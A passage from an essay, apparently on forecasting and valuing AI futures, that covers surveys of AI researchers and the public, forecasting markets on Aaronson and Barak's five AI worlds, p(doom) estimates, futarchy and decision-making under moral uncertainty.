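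These replies work best for people who don't exist yet. Carlsmith concedes that a small child is somewhere between a lump of clay and a finished agent, so her parents can't simply ask what she would want them to teach her. Most of one generation's influence on the next is of this kind. So someone can accept his distinction and still be unsure whether a school that teaches children not to mind cameras is manipulating them.

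Lewis's worry has a simpler form that doesn't depend on his metaethics. If we might be wrong about what is good, fixing our descendants' values would make any mistakes in ours permanent. Lewis remarked that it was fortunate that Plato never had the power to carry out his educational theories. Carlsmith distinguishes between steering away from a future one would find worthless and locking in the values one has today, and wants to leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection. Leaving that room would require some idea of which changes are likely.

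In 2021, the philosopher John Danaher proposed that scholars study this systematically. He called the project *axiological futurism*, from "axiology", the theory of value. Forecasters often predict new machines in detail but assume that people will judge them by today's standards. Danaher wants them to map the values that a society could come to hold and ask which of these technology makes more likely. An assessor might expect most people in 2070 to accept the cameras. They might accept them because decades of audits had found no abuse, because nobody remembered life without them, or because those who minded had moved away. Danaher's method could help her estimate how likely each explanation is, but she would still have to decide which changes of mind to welcome.

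## Asking and forecasting whether the outcome will be good

An assessor who has checked her own verdict may want to compare it with what other people expect. She can start with surveys, several of which have asked AI researchers or the public directly whether AI will turn out well.

### Surveys that ask for a verdict

The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Participants assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. They then divide 100 per cent among five answers to show how positive or negative they expect its overall long-run impact on humanity to be. The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 figures,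 based on 2,704 responses, from *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*.

| Impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

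(The medians don't add up to 100 because each is the middle answer for its own row.) Many individual researchers took both extremes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68 per cent of participants in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three.

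The latest wave, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 per cent replied. Participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity at a median of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 per cent.

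AI Impacts also asked participants what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the latest wave, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. About half the researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so some of them apparently see a serious risk and still don't want progress to slow down. They may think that slowing down wouldn't help, which is a factual belief, or that the benefits are worth the risk, which is partly a value judgement.

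For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 American experts who had written about AI. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, made a smaller and more international comparison between 76 people who work on AI and 212 who don't. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their percentages are rough. They found that 31 per cent of the practitioners and 4 per cent of the public were in favour of allowing companies to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent. About a third of the practitioners strongly denied that AI can be creative, compared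 with 74 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any production of new ideas as creative, while other people may also require intention. If so, showing both groups more of what AI produces wouldn't bring their views on AI's creativity much closer.

### Why the answers are hard to interpret

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Karl, answer AI Impacts' five-way question. Both give a 60 per cent chance that machines will run most companies and government offices while people live comfortably but have little influence. Both give 30 per cent to a future in which people stay in charge and get richer, and 10 per cent to one in which everyone dies. Ines thinks the first future would be good on balance, and Karl thinks it would be extremely bad. So Ines puts 10 per cent on "extremely bad" and Karl puts 70. A reader of the results would think Karl was more pessimistic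 about what will happen, even though the two forecasts are identical.

AI Impacts reduces this ambiguity by giving human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. But in doing so it also decides for participants that extinction is extremely bad. Hanson rated an em era that ends in human extinction above a future without AI. A participant who shared his view and expected such an era would have to choose between following the example and giving their own opinion.

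Pew's question leaves even more to the respondent, who has to decide which effects count and whose lives matter most. The experts and the public disagree about some facts. In the same survey, 64 per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. Portfolio also reports a panel study in which the public expected less progress than experts did in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For instance, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10 per cent. It isn't obvious how this should affect people's verdicts, since someone who expects little from AI has less to hope for and less to fear. The figures also don't show how much of the gap between 56 and 17 per cent comes from the two groups caring about different things.

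To find out, a survey would need to ask people to rate several neutrally described outcomes and estimate the probability of each. Kitagawa's formula could then split the gap into a part due to different ratings and a part due to different probabilities. Asking participants what they pictured when they filled in "extremely bad" would also help.

Even the ratings may not be comparable, because people use scales differently. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues showed a way round this in 2004. In their surveys, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans could vote out their government. King's team also had both groups rate how much say some imaginary people had, including a man with no clean water who couldn't vote and thought no official cared. The Chinese respondents rated the imaginary people generously too, and the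 order reversed after the team corrected for this. A survey about AI could likewise have everyone rate the society of 2070 before rating the future they expect.

### The five worlds on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms seem to avoid these problems because their users predict something that will eventually either happen or not, and earn scores for accuracy. Metaculus' *FAQ* requires questions to concern objective facts that are "not a matter of opinion", and contrasts them with opinion polls, which often have no single right answer. The question about Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds is a hard case for that rule, since two of the worlds differ mainly in whether people would like them.

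People have also bet on the five worlds with play money on the site Manifold. Manifold's moderators will choose the winner of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150, and the person who created *Which AI future will we get?* will choose the winner of that market.

| World | Metaculus, January 2025 | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, moderators judge, December 2025 | Manifold, creator judges, September 2024 | Manifold, creator judges, later |
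|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 29.5% | 11.8% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Futurama | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% | 18% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 19.2% | 24.7% | 9% | 31% | 9% |
| Singularia | 12.8% | 20% | 38% | 23% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7.7% | 16.5% | 7% | 22% | 30% |

Later in 2025, when Metaculus had 245 forecasters on the question, Futurama stood at 30.6 per cent and AI-Dystopia at 24.4 per cent. On the Manifold market that the moderators will judge, Futurama stood at 36 per cent and AI-Dystopia at 9 per cent. This difference doesn't imply that Metaculus' forecasters expect more surveillance and inequality than Manifold's traders do.

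One reason is that the dates differ by a century. Metaculus' question closes at the end of 2049, and Metaculus says that what seems to be the same question resolves to whichever scenario occurs first. If a surveillance state arises in 2040 and benevolent machines replace it in 2100, AI-Dystopia should win on Metaculus and Singularia on Manifold, so one person could give both sets of figures without contradicting herself.

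The judges differ too. Whoever moderates Manifold in 2150 will presumably have grown up in the world they are judging, with whatever values it has given them. A commenter on the other market joked that if AI-Dystopia comes about, the market will be forced to resolve as Singularia. He has a point, because the more oppressive a regime is, the less likely anyone is to say so honestly. (After Paperclipalypse there would be nobody to judge and nobody to collect the winnings.)

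The traders also lack a shared standard. On Manifold, Futurama means that AI "produces great advances" and AI-Dystopia means that it "produces great harm", while civilisation recognisably continues in both. One commenter asked where great harm lies on a scale from a super-TikTok to a close call with extinction. Another asked whether more power for the rich would count. Somebody answered the first with a list of harms written by ChatGPT, and found it satisfactory as long as AI didn't do enough good to cancel them out. But people disagree about whether the good cancels out the harm, and the page has no rule for deciding.

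The traders also have little reason to think about 2150. The creator of the market with moderators says that 2050 may be too early for a correct answer, but that both dates are too late for people who bet for profit. When someone asked why anybody would buy, the answer was that the price might go up. The creator of the other market says it is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". He plans to treat the market's probabilities as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it, though he may overrule them if he thinks they are wrong. So a trader in that market is partly predicting what other traders will think.

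We can't read much into the gap between Manifold and Metaculus, because Manifold's own figures differ by more, both between its two markets and over time. The two markets have the same date and almost the same options, yet Paperclipalypse is at 7 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other. In the second market, AI-Dystopia was at 31 per cent in September 2024 and later fell to 9 per cent.

Some movements are easier to interpret, such as AI-Fizzle's fall on Metaculus from 29.5 per cent in January 2025 to 11.8 per cent in July. That world depends mainly on how much AI changes, so the fall probably reflects a change in beliefs about the facts, though 35 new forecasters also joined between those dates.

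Metaculus reserves this kind of multiple-choice question for options that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Aaronson and Barak's worlds can mix, so they don't meet the first requirement. For outcomes that can occur together, Metaculus recommends a group of separate questions, which would let forecasters give probabilities for both less poverty and more surveillance.

### Three ways to rewrite the question

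Metaculus gives an example of how to repair a vague question. "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor one, and it suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. An assessor who starts with a value-laden question can do something similar in three ways:

1. Drop the verdict, and forecast conditions that someone can measure.
2. Name the judges, and forecast what they will say.
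3. State a standard of value, and forecast whether the world will meet it.

Here is what happens to "Will AI lead to a dystopia by 2050?"

| Method | New question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable conditions | On 1 January 2050, what share of the world's people will live where police may use live facial recognition in public without a court order? What share of adults aged 25 to 54 will have paid work? What share of all wealth will the richest 0.1 per cent own? | Whether those figures amount to a dystopia |
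| Named judges | In 2050, will most of a random sample of 20,000 adults from twenty named countries say, in anonymous interviews, that they live in a dystopia? | Whether they are right |
| Stated standard | Call a country a dystopia if most of its adults can't leave it, can't vote out its government and risk prison for criticising it. On 1 January 2050, will over half the world's people live in such countries? | Whether the standard is a good one |

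If a question is defined by measurable conditions, forecasters can disagree only about facts, but the assessor has to decide for herself whether the outcome is good, and the conditions may omit something important. Asking named judges gives her a verdict, though she may not agree with it. The resolution rule also has to cover the case in which nobody can interview the judges. If the question resolved as "no" in that case, a government could avoid the verdict by banning pollsters.

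A stated standard lets people with opposed values forecast together. Hanson and Alexander could both estimate how likely the world is to meet the standard in the table, even if both think the standard is bad. By that standard, the society of 2070, with its cameras and its few hundred owners, isn't a dystopia as long as people can vote and speak freely. Anyone who objects can propose another standard and ask for a forecast based on it.

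None of the new questions mentions AI. The original question was whether AI would *lead to* a dystopia, and answering it requires comparing the actual world with one that nobody will observe. A commenter on Manifold similarly said that it may be hard to tell whether AI or automation in general was responsible. The nearest substitute is a pair of conditional forecasts, which Metaculus also offers. Forecasters estimate the share of people under facial recognition if AI can do most paid work by 2040, and again if it can't. The difference between the two estimates shows how they expect facial recognition to correlate with advanced AI, but AI may not be the cause of that difference.

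Forecasts of what judges will say are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would later say that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer for 2030 was 23 per cent. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected that description after a forum user called titotal objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of 23 per cent is compatible with very different beliefs. The experts might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose that scenario, which would rule out a majority, or they might see a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will.

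A market at Manifold (2024) uses judges differently, by having people bet on what probability of an extremely bad outcome the researchers in a future AI Impacts survey will give. The question resolves as soon as the survey is out, so traders don't have to wait for the outcome itself. But a trader who is sure the researchers are wrong should still bet on what they will say.

### Whose verdict?

Whether 2050 counts as good can depend more on who judges it than on anything that happens before then, since people today might reject a society full of cameras that people in 2050 are content with.

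People alive now are the easiest to ask. A pollster could show the description of 2070 to a random sample this year and have a result within weeks. But respondents would be judging a few paragraphs, and some would picture soup queues, as Tom did. People living in that future will know what it is like, but they may think less of things simply because they can't have them. A survey of them would also leave out anyone whom the changes killed or prevented from being born.

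A third possibility is to ask people today, once they have had a chance to think it over. Nobody can poll fully informed versions of the public, but the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls come fairly close. Organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and poll them before and after. A forecasting question could be "Will most participants in such a poll next year call the society of 2070 acceptable?" That would separate people's judgement of a described future from its probability, which other forecasters could estimate.

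Which judges to choose depends on the purpose. An official who wants to predict whether people in 2050 will riot needs to know how they will judge the outcome, even if the cameras have shaped their values. If she is deciding whether to install the cameras, she has to choose between present and future values herself, because forecasting can't settle which to use.

### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People who discuss AI risk often quote their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will end in disaster. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and other researchers gave their own figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of these figures.

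| Who | Probability of extinction | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Within ten years | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | No date given | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

One person could hold all three of these opinions, although they look very different. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the world will neither regulate AI nor slow it down. If she accepts Williams' figure, her probability within three years is at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent. Her probability within ten years must be at least as high, so it is above 10 per cent, and her total over all time could still be 50 per cent.

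Deadlines also change when forecasts are repeated. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade, but the summary at the top refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

"Doom" may also cover more than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces AI Impacts' wording, which includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so participants have to decide what disempowerment is as severe as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more precise, and counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over important decisions and never again have a realistic way to recover it. But someone who would be glad to leave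 government to wise machines might not count that as doom or want it in the same total as everyone's death.

The wording affects the answers even when values have little to do with it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers asked the general version. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the mention of losing control probably brought a vivid scenario to mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds large effects of wording in expert surveys. In the latest wave, researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

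Kauk asked 241 language models the general version of the question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent among the models, and from 0 to 70 per cent among human researchers in 2023. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating published estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. That agreement may still mislead people who ask a chatbot for its p(doom) and mistake the answer for an expert consensus.

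A usable forecasting question names an event, a deadline and any conditions. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this spring about AI causing the deaths of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That outcome is measurable, but it includes a disaster from which humanity recovers within decades and excludes a permanent, bloodless dictatorship. Someone who cares mainly about the dictatorship needs a separate forecast of it.

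### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government that separates forecasts from values. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which might start from national income and add terms for things such as leisure and health. Betting markets would then determine which policies to adopt.

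Suppose someone proposes putting cameras on every street. Traders bet in one market on what national welfare will be if the proposal passes, and in another on what it will be if it fails. The organisers cancel the bets in the market whose condition doesn't come true and return the money. The prices therefore estimate welfare with and without the cameras. If the estimate with cameras is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law. Nobody has to persuade the voters that cameras prevent crime, because traders who are wrong about it lose money to those who are right.

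One objection is that the prices may reflect correlations with a policy rather than its effects. Suppose cameras always raise the welfare score by 5 points. Without them, the score is 60 in a crime wave and 80 otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely. A government with private warning of crime waves might adopt cameras in 80 per cent of them and only 20 per cent of other cases. The average score is then 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 85 = 69 with cameras and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76 without them, so the market would make a helpful policy look harmful. This problem disappears if the decision depends only on information the traders have, or if a lottery decides some cases and only the bets on those cases count, though a real government would find either arrangement awkward.

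Critics also worry that a rich company could buy the result it wants by pushing up a price. Hanson replies that other traders can profit by betting against a manipulator. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, traders with an incentive to distort prices failed to make them less accurate. That is encouraging, but the participants were playing for small sums, whereas a camera manufacturer might willingly lose millions on bets to win a national contract.

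The delay is at least as serious for transformative technology. The Manifold creator's remark about profit-seeking bets applies to any market on welfare in 2150, and traders might not care much about 2050 either. Futarchy could use an earlier measure, such as welfare after five years, but that would miss a lasting dictatorship that takes ten years to form.

The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, objected in 2007 that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily. People often discover what they value by seeing what a policy does. Voters who have never lived under constant observation might leave privacy out of the welfare measure, and the market would then approve any camera that raised income by a fraction of a per cent. After a few years they could vote to add privacy to the measure. That works if they can still reverse the policy, but not if the cameras have meanwhile helped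 a government to abolish elections.

### Values in the choice of measures

The same difficulty affects ordinary forecasts, because somebody has to choose what to measure. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) notes that economists who forecast the effects of automation mostly study output and employment, and rarely ask how the transition would affect people's well-being. Each of these forecasts may be free of value judgements, but a government that relies on all of them will know much more about income than about loneliness, and will probably give income more weight in its plans.

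Metaculus' improved question about the United States has a similar feature. For Freedom in the World, analysts at the organisation Freedom House award points for things like fair elections and independent courts. Forecasters can predict the score without sharing Freedom House's idea of freedom. But someone who thinks nobody is free without a secure income would have chosen another index, and the score could rise while the country became less free by her standard.

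Values also affect how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

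Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Forecasting platforms work much as Jeffrey wanted, and a good scoring rule supports him. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says *q* gets a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

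*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Someone who thinks a dystopia has a 10 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.09 if she says so, and 0.13 if she says 30 per cent because she would rather give a false alarm than miss a disaster. The rule rewards her for keeping her fears out of the number.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. That seems to me too strong, because a forecaster can say 10 per cent today and 12 per cent tomorrow without the first figure having been a mistake. But she does have to decide when to stop looking for evidence, and it is reasonable for her to look longer when more depends on the answer.

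Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found such decisions at much earlier stages of research. In her main example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver from studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer risks overregulating a chemical, while not counting them risks leaving people exposed to it. Douglas thinks values may help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but must never take the place of evidence.

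The person who resolves a forecasting question may face the same choice as the pathologists. Suppose that in 2050 the police of a large country need a court order to use facial recognition, but the courts grant every request within a second. If she decides that the country in effect requires no court order, she might raise a false alarm, but if she decides that it does require one, she might hide the surveillance the question was meant to detect. The question's writers can reduce her discretion by saying in advance how to treat doubtful cases, but then they have to decide which mistake would be worse.

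## Deciding when verdicts still differ

A government has to choose between proceeding with a powerful new technology and delaying it for twenty years. Its advisers, A and B, think that society will change slowly, that machines will take over nearly all work, or that humanity will go extinct. They agree on the probability of each outcome but disagree about how good near-total automation would be.

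| | Slow change | Near-total automation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the government proceeds | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability if it delays | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value to A | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Value to B | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Each adviser multiplies the value of each world by its probability and adds up the results. By A's values, proceeding scores 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 72, and delaying scores 70. By B's values, proceeding scores 24 and delaying scores 38. So A would proceed and B would delay, only because they value automation differently.

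Now suppose they both think extinction is much worse, and give it −100 instead of 0.

| Version of the example | A: proceed | A: delay | B: proceed | B: delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 70 | 24 | 38 | A proceeds, B delays |
| Extinction at −100 | 52 | 60 | 4 | 28 | Both delay |
| Extinction at −100, and delay is more dangerous | 52 | 8 | 4 | −16 | Both proceed |

In the last row, delaying leads to slow change with probability 0.3, automation with 0.3 and extinction with 0.4, perhaps because a careless rival would build the technology first. A still rates automation 80 points higher than B does, but this difference no longer affects what either would do. They could argue about whether a good life includes work without changing the decision, but even a brief investigation of the rival might reverse it.

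The size of a disagreement about value is a poor guide to whether it will change the decision. In the original version, an adviser who shares the other two ratings will proceed only if she rates automation above 90. Two advisers who rate it 20 and 80 would both delay, but two who rate it 85 and 95 would choose differently.

Adding the advisers' scores can't settle the original dispute until somebody decides how many of A's points equal one of B's. As the scores stand, the totals are 96 for proceeding and 108 for delaying. But A's numbers only show how she compares the worlds with one another, and she would make the same choices if she multiplied them all by ten. The totals would then be 744 for proceeding and 738 for delaying, so the government would proceed instead of delaying, although nobody had changed their mind. For the same reason, B's gap of 14 points doesn't show that he cares more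 than A, whose gap is 2.

### When one person is unsure which values are right

The minister who must choose is 60 per cent confident that adviser A's values are right and 40 per cent confident that adviser B's are. If she is an anti-realist, she can take "right" to mean "what I would favour after some ideal process of reflection", as MacAskill suggests in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on improving the long-term future.

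The minister could follow the values she thinks are more likely to be right, and proceed. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this rule My Favorite Theory and argue that its verdict depends on how one counts theories. Suppose she notices that A's values come in two versions, which differ only on a detail unrelated to this choice, and gives each a 30 per cent chance of being right. B's values, at 40 per cent, are now her favourite, so under the rule she should delay, even though nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

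The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, a doctor called Susan must divide a drug between a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Treating only one patient would be exactly right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting the drug would be slightly wrong on both. Splitting it seems sensible, even though Susan is certain that it isn't the best option.

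MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a particular moral theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average over all the theories a person takes seriously, weighted by her confidence in each. For the minister, proceeding scores 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 24 = 52.8 and delaying scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 38 = 57.2. She should delay even though she thinks A is probably right, because delaying is only 2 points worse than proceeding by A's values but 14 points better by B's. She would have to be more than 87.5 per cent confident in A's values for proceeding to score higher.

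They argue for this mainly by analogy. People use the same method whether they are uncertain about biology or the weather, so it would be arbitrary to change methods just because the uncertainty is about morality.

However, the minister has just added A's points to B's. This made no sense when the points represented two people's preferences, and it isn't obvious that it makes sense when they represent two theories one person is considering. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons between theories seem natural. If two views differ about a single issue, we can assume they agree about how much everything else matters. A and B differ only about automation, so it seems natural to put them on the same scale.

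There can be more than one natural scale. Suppose we multiply B's values by five, to get 300 for slow change, 100 for automation and 0 for extinction. He would still make the same choices, but he now agrees with A about how much better automation is than extinction, and differs only in valuing slow change far more. With 90 per cent confidence in A's values, the minister should proceed if she uses the original scale and delay if she uses the new one. MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as people. He may now value animals more or people less, and eating meat becomes a grave moral risk only in the first case. They think that both interpretations are legitimate and that a person should divide her confidence between them.

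A seemingly natural scale can also let one theory dominate. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares the view that we should maximise total happiness with the view that we should maximise average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, someone should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that only the average matters, a result Hedden thinks is crazy.

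For theories with no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's numbers so that every theory has the same variance. If the minister did this with just her two options, the gap between proceeding and delaying would be the same size for A as for B, and she would follow the likelier values after all. She would have to include more options for the rescaled numbers to reflect that the choice is minor by A's standards.

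The method also fails if a theory treats something as infinitely bad. Suppose the minister gives a tiny probability to the view that extinction would be infinitely bad. Both her options carry some risk of extinction, so both score minus infinity and she can't compare them. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, for example if there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty.

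### Uncertainty about metaethics itself

The minister may also be unsure whether realism is true. If it is, her numbers are estimates of how good each world would be. If subjectivism is true, they measure how strongly she would favour each world, and it is hard to say how many points of goodness equal one point of favour.

One proposal is to ignore anti-realism on the grounds that things matter more if realism is true. On this view, even a minister who thinks realism unlikely should act as if it were true, since she has little to lose if she is wrong. But this is plausible only if she would care much less about extinction after losing her belief in objective values, and most people probably wouldn't. Error theory may be easier to deal with, since if no option is morally better than any other, the theory doesn't affect the comparison between them.

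Expressivists have their own problem, which is explaining moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues observe that a person can have low confidence that autonomy is of enormous value and high confidence that bodily pleasure is of moderate value. This is easy to describe if these judgements are beliefs, because how firmly she believes something is separate from what she believes. But if they are desires, each seems to have only one strength, which can't represent both how confident she is and how valuable she thinks the thing is.

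James Lenman and Michael Ridge reply that a moral judgement expresses both a desire and a belief about what an ideal adviser would want. Both measure how important a matter is by the strength of the adviser's desire, and Lenman measures how sure a person is by the strength of her belief about the adviser. But the minister could also doubt whether that adviser's approval makes anything right. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that expressivists will find it surprisingly difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to account for moral uncertainty. An expressivist minister is still plainly uncertain, so this problem for her theory gives her no reason to stop hedging.

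She could avoid adding up numbers by imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to her confidence in it, and asking what the members would agree on. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour such an approach for deciding which values to give AI systems. They argue that uncertainty should affect the decision even if a person's values are correct. In their example, it would be wrong for an engineer to build her values into an AI when she has evidence, even misleading evidence, that evolution has made them worthless as a guide to the truth.

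### Would reflection bring people together?

A and B might not come to agree, even with a lot of thought. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that people in general probably wouldn't agree closely enough. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. To reach one of those futures by agreement, most people with power would have to arrive at the right values and also want to act on them.

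People today agree about a lot, such as the importance of health and wealth, but Forethought warns against inferring much from this. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might aim to create minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wishes to satisfy, which the second would regard as close to worthless.

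People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement is also a result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation soon after pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

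Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider how the prospects for convergence depend on metaethics. If realism is true, there are correct values for people to converge on, but most people may well find them strange, even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. If they don't necessarily motivate people, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, as many people do who believe they ought to give more to charity.

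If subjectivism is true, what a person ought to want is much closer to what she already wants, but people have less reason to converge on the same values. Even two people who become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had. They may also reflect differently. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one might immediately give up the intuition, while the other might give up the theory. Removing factual errors and contradictions wouldn't settle which of them was reflecting properly.

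The argument about realism seems to apply mainly to non-naturalists. On Boyd's view, goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, so the truth about it is unlikely to seem alien to people. Moorhouse and MacAskill could answer that future people may alter their own needs, or create minds with different needs. That is reasonable, but the difficulty would then come from what technology does to people, and it would arise whether or not realism is true.

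The argument about subjectivism depends heavily on the target being narrow. Someone who wants everyone to be healthy, free and reasonably happy doesn't need their neighbours to agree about the best possible experience. They can be almost entirely satisfied with a future that a demanding utilitarian would consider a terrible waste. Failure to converge is therefore a disaster only for people whose values are hard to satisfy.

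Another objection is that AI systems far wiser than any philosopher may settle these questions. Forethought agrees that they could correct many factual errors and produce better moral arguments, but doubts that people would follow their advice. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and they ask how to carry out their plans, not whether their values are wrong. Similarly, a man who suspects that after countless years of reflection he would no longer see any reason to favour his partner over a stranger will probably still buy her a birthday present.

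MacAskill once thought that a future in which humanity survives would have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. The arguments in the essay raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, and they show that he thinks reaching the target is difficult but far from hopeless.

### Trade and compromise

His optimism comes mostly from trade. A and B can bargain without changing their values or comparing their scales. Suppose A will otherwise get her way. B offers to support automating dangerous jobs during the delay, which adds 5 points on A's scale and takes 3 off his. If A accepts, she gets 75 on her scale instead of 72, and he gets 35 on his instead of 24.

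Forethought imagines much larger bargains. Perhaps most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can sometimes share the same resources. One group that values bliss and another that values wisdom might agree to create people who have plenty of both.

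Bargains are harder to find when both groups want as much as possible of things that can't be combined, so similar values can be worse for trade than different ones. Two people who want the world to worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about forests.

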